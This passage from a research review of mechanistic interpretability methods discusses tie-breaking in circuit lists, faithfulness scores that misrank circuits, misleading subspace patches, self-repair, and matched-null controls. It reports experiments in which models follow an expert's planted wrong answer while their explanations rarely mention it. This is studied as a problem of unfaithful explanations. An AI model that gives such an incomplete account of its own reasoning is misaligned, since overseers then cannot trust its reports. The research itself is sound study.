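The problem also arises in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass causal tests on the same network. One response they discuss is to require an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. Testing with wrong notes as well as right ones provides one such criterion.

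### Choices that change the reported circuit

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training forced 75% of the weights to zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. They then measured the overlap between the lists by dividing the number of heads on both by the number on at least one.

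On successful predictions, the average overlap was 0.666, about what two lists with eight heads in common would give. However, many heads had equal scores, and the program had always broken ties in the same order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on average. This undermines the claim that the two models shared most of their heads, but it doesn't show that the extraction method failed, since different models may really use different heads. Anyone who reports a list of copying heads should state how they broke ties.

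Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found a problem with faithfulness scores themselves. To score a circuit, a researcher replaces the signals outside it, which also changes the inputs that the circuit receives. A circuit may score well because it tolerates these unusual inputs rather than because the model uses it. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits, measuring behaviour $Q$ as the share of new prompts on which a circuit reproduced the full model's answer. (One task instead counted correct answers.) The faithfulness score $F$ misranks a better circuit $B$ and a worse one $W$ if

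$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B) .$$

On four tasks with ordinary language models, this happened in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on which method had found the circuits. Many of these mistakes were minor, since the preferred circuits were only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse on average. The rate across all four methods rose to 41.2% with zeros as replacements. In InterpBench models, the score sometimes ranked a worse circuit above the known one.

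To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, so the result shows that altered inputs contributed to these errors, but it doesn't show that one simple correction would prevent them. Their measure of behaviour also involved replacing signals outside the circuit, so it doesn't directly measure the true mechanism.

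### Misleading patches and backup components

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching only some directions in an activation can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and make the model behave as if the researcher had changed the intended feature.

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks the sum, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is zero on every ordinary prompt. For two prompts with different sums, the activations are $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Replacing the whole activation has no effect on the output, because the second coordinate is zero in both. But if the researcher patches only the direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the activation changes by

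$$u\,\bigl(u \cdot (1,0)\bigr) = (0.5,\ 0.5) .$$

The second coordinate is now 0.5, so the output may change even though the model never used the sum. If the prompt contains a correct note, a patch like this could make a copied answer look computed.

Makelov and colleagues argue that such patches need additional evidence, not that they are unfit for interpretability. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes their case. Replacing the whole activation would have exposed the problem in the example above, and Merin's protocol includes that comparison. In the task with capitals, neither the clamp nor the full replacement had any effect at the last prompt token, so the clamp had not activated a dormant pathway there.

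Ablation can also miss a component that the model uses, because backup components take over when it is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this compensation in experiments that removed components involved in recalling facts.

The compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text, by removing each head and comparing the change in the correct token's logit with that head's own contribution to it. For many heads in later layers, other components made up part of the loss, but removing the head still had a small, noticeable effect. Similar compensation occurred in models of other sizes and families.

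### Interventions that change the mechanism

A researcher's intervention may also change how a model reaches an answer. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University tested this in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026) with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it written working for 256 sums of three-digit numbers, with steps such as "111+400=511, 511+30=541". They then changed a digit, for example 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result changed to match.

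On average, the model did so 39.3% of the time. In one step, it only had to copy the sum from its working. It copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one, so it must have had another source in those cases. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after a change, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 responses they labelled by hand.

They suspected that the model normally relied on its working but stopped doing so when it detected an error. For one of the addition steps, they therefore fixed the model's attention patterns to those from other runs:

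| Attention patterns | Result follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| From other sums with an altered number | 14.7% |
| From other sums with correct working | 73.3% |

Holding the attention fixed didn't by itself make the model follow the altered number, since patterns from runs with errors had no such effect. The model evidently shifted its attention when a number was wrong. The experiment can't show exactly what the model would have done undisturbed, because forcing its attention is also an intervention. A few other steps showed similar patterns, though most were weaker.

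A model that rejects a note of 87 may still copy a note of 95, because only the wrong note makes it change its method. Kang and colleagues found that changes in layers 5 to 19 affected the result more often than changes in earlier or later layers. A researcher could try the same with a note by leaving 95 in the prompt and patching in the activations for 87 at a middle layer, after the model could have detected errors but before its answer is determined.

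### Comparing each result with a matched null

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes pairing every favourable statistic with a matched null, the result of a similar procedure with the identity of the variable removed. If the null shows a similar effect, the statistic isn't evidence for that variable in particular.

Eftekharizadeh told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of answers with that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, so the source of most of these answers is known. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then looked for evidence that the models still used the expert's choice internally when they explained their answers.

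| Evidence | Favourable result | Matched null |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry much of the effect | 1.85 times the effect of random components, below the required 2.0 | Random components of the same type and layer |
| Activations from the answer affect the explanation | The measured output moves by 0.194 | Activations from a prompt naming another option move it by 0.189 |
| A direction encodes the expert's choice | Erasing it has a measurable effect | A direction fitted to shuffled labels has 61–76% of that effect |

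The last result comes from Llama-3.2-3B, where the direction predicted the internal differences between options very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Erasing it also had a larger effect than erasing a random direction that matched the overall spread of the activations. Without the shuffled labels, the result would have looked convincing. Eftekharizadeh requires the ratio

$$R = \frac{|\text{effect of the null}|}{|\text{effect of the real direction}|}$$

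to be below 0.5 even at the upper end of its confidence interval.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met this requirement for one type of intervention. But the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as the shuffled one and twelve times as much as the random one, which could explain its larger effect. Shuffling is also an imperfect control because it changes which options occur together. When a comparison fails, Eftekharizadeh treats the model's use of the information as "not established" rather than disproven.

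These comparisons concern explanations, but Eftekharizadeh's preliminary experiment on Qwen3-1.7B is closer to detecting copied answers. With a more explicit cue, 24 of 476 components carried 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as comparable components chosen at random. The method could therefore locate a known influence from the prompt. However, the ratio was only 1.28 for the effect on the whole output, and the experiment used only 35 questions.

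The same standard would work for a direction that is supposed to represent the digit in a note. The researcher would fit the direction once with the correct labels and once with the notes' digits shuffled among the prompts, then compare the effects on the answer and the sizes of the changes to the activations.

### Distance from frontier models

Some of this research uses recent frontier models as investigators. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could explain the role of each component in 84 known circuits based on InterpBench. The agents used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a smaller open model. The best agent assigned 79% of components to the right one of five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. The best result for describing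 the whole task was 83%.

Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of its 10 components, judged against an earlier analysis by other researchers. This is encouraging for automating the work, but the earlier analysis could itself be wrong, and Llama-3-8B is a small model.

All the circuits known by construction are in very small networks. The checks on ordinary models described in this section used models with at most 20 billion parameters, and mostly eight billion or fewer. Some of these models are weak even at simple arithmetic. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1 8B got 96% of additions and 88% of subtractions right, but Gemma-2 2B got only 65% and 43%. Frontier models are much more capable, though it is hard to state exactly how much larger they are because their developers generally don't publish their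 sizes. A more capable model probably has more ways to reach the same answer and may be better at detecting a false note, and both would make these tests harder to interpret.

The table lists the checks for each test. In a known case, the researchers controlled the source of the answer or could establish that source independently.

| Test | Models tried | Known cases passed | Known failures | Still untested |
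|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the note or the working | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, open models | Wrong notes reveal copying when the model repeats them | GPT-OSS-20B changed its method when a number was wrong | Whether models treat right and wrong notes alike |
| Finding copying heads | Models of up to 13 billion parameters | Repeated random tokens; false statements in the prompt | Some high-scoring heads hardly matter; roles vary by subject | A right note beside a sum the model can do |
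| Attributing answers to the prompt | Open models of up to 32 billion parameters; GPT-6.1 Sol for masking | Facts that appear only once in a document | Repeated facts hide one another; rankings change when the model knows the answer | Hiding a note and the operands together |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, small open models | A cosine worked backwards from the user's suggestion | Graphs can miss knowledge that only directs attention | A right note beside a sum the model can do |
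| Testing intermediate values | Ouro-1.4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, small transformers | The clamp finds unwritten values that the model uses | The swap also detects unused values; the clamp can miss values that overlap with copies | Prompts with notes |
| Classifying the source from activations | Open models of four to eight billion parameters | Names copied from a passage or recalled from memory | Accuracy falls when an unrelated paragraph contains the answer | Copied against computed answers when the note is right |
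| Random-weight controls for optimised prompts | BERT, OPT-1.3b and other small models | Prompts that exploit the most common answer | The control can't identify the source of a single answer | Prompts meant to bring out addition |
| Automatic circuit search | InterpBench models, language models of up to eight billion parameters | Known circuits in small models, with ACDC and EAP-IG doing best | Scores can prefer the worse of two circuits | A model with separate circuits for copying and adding |
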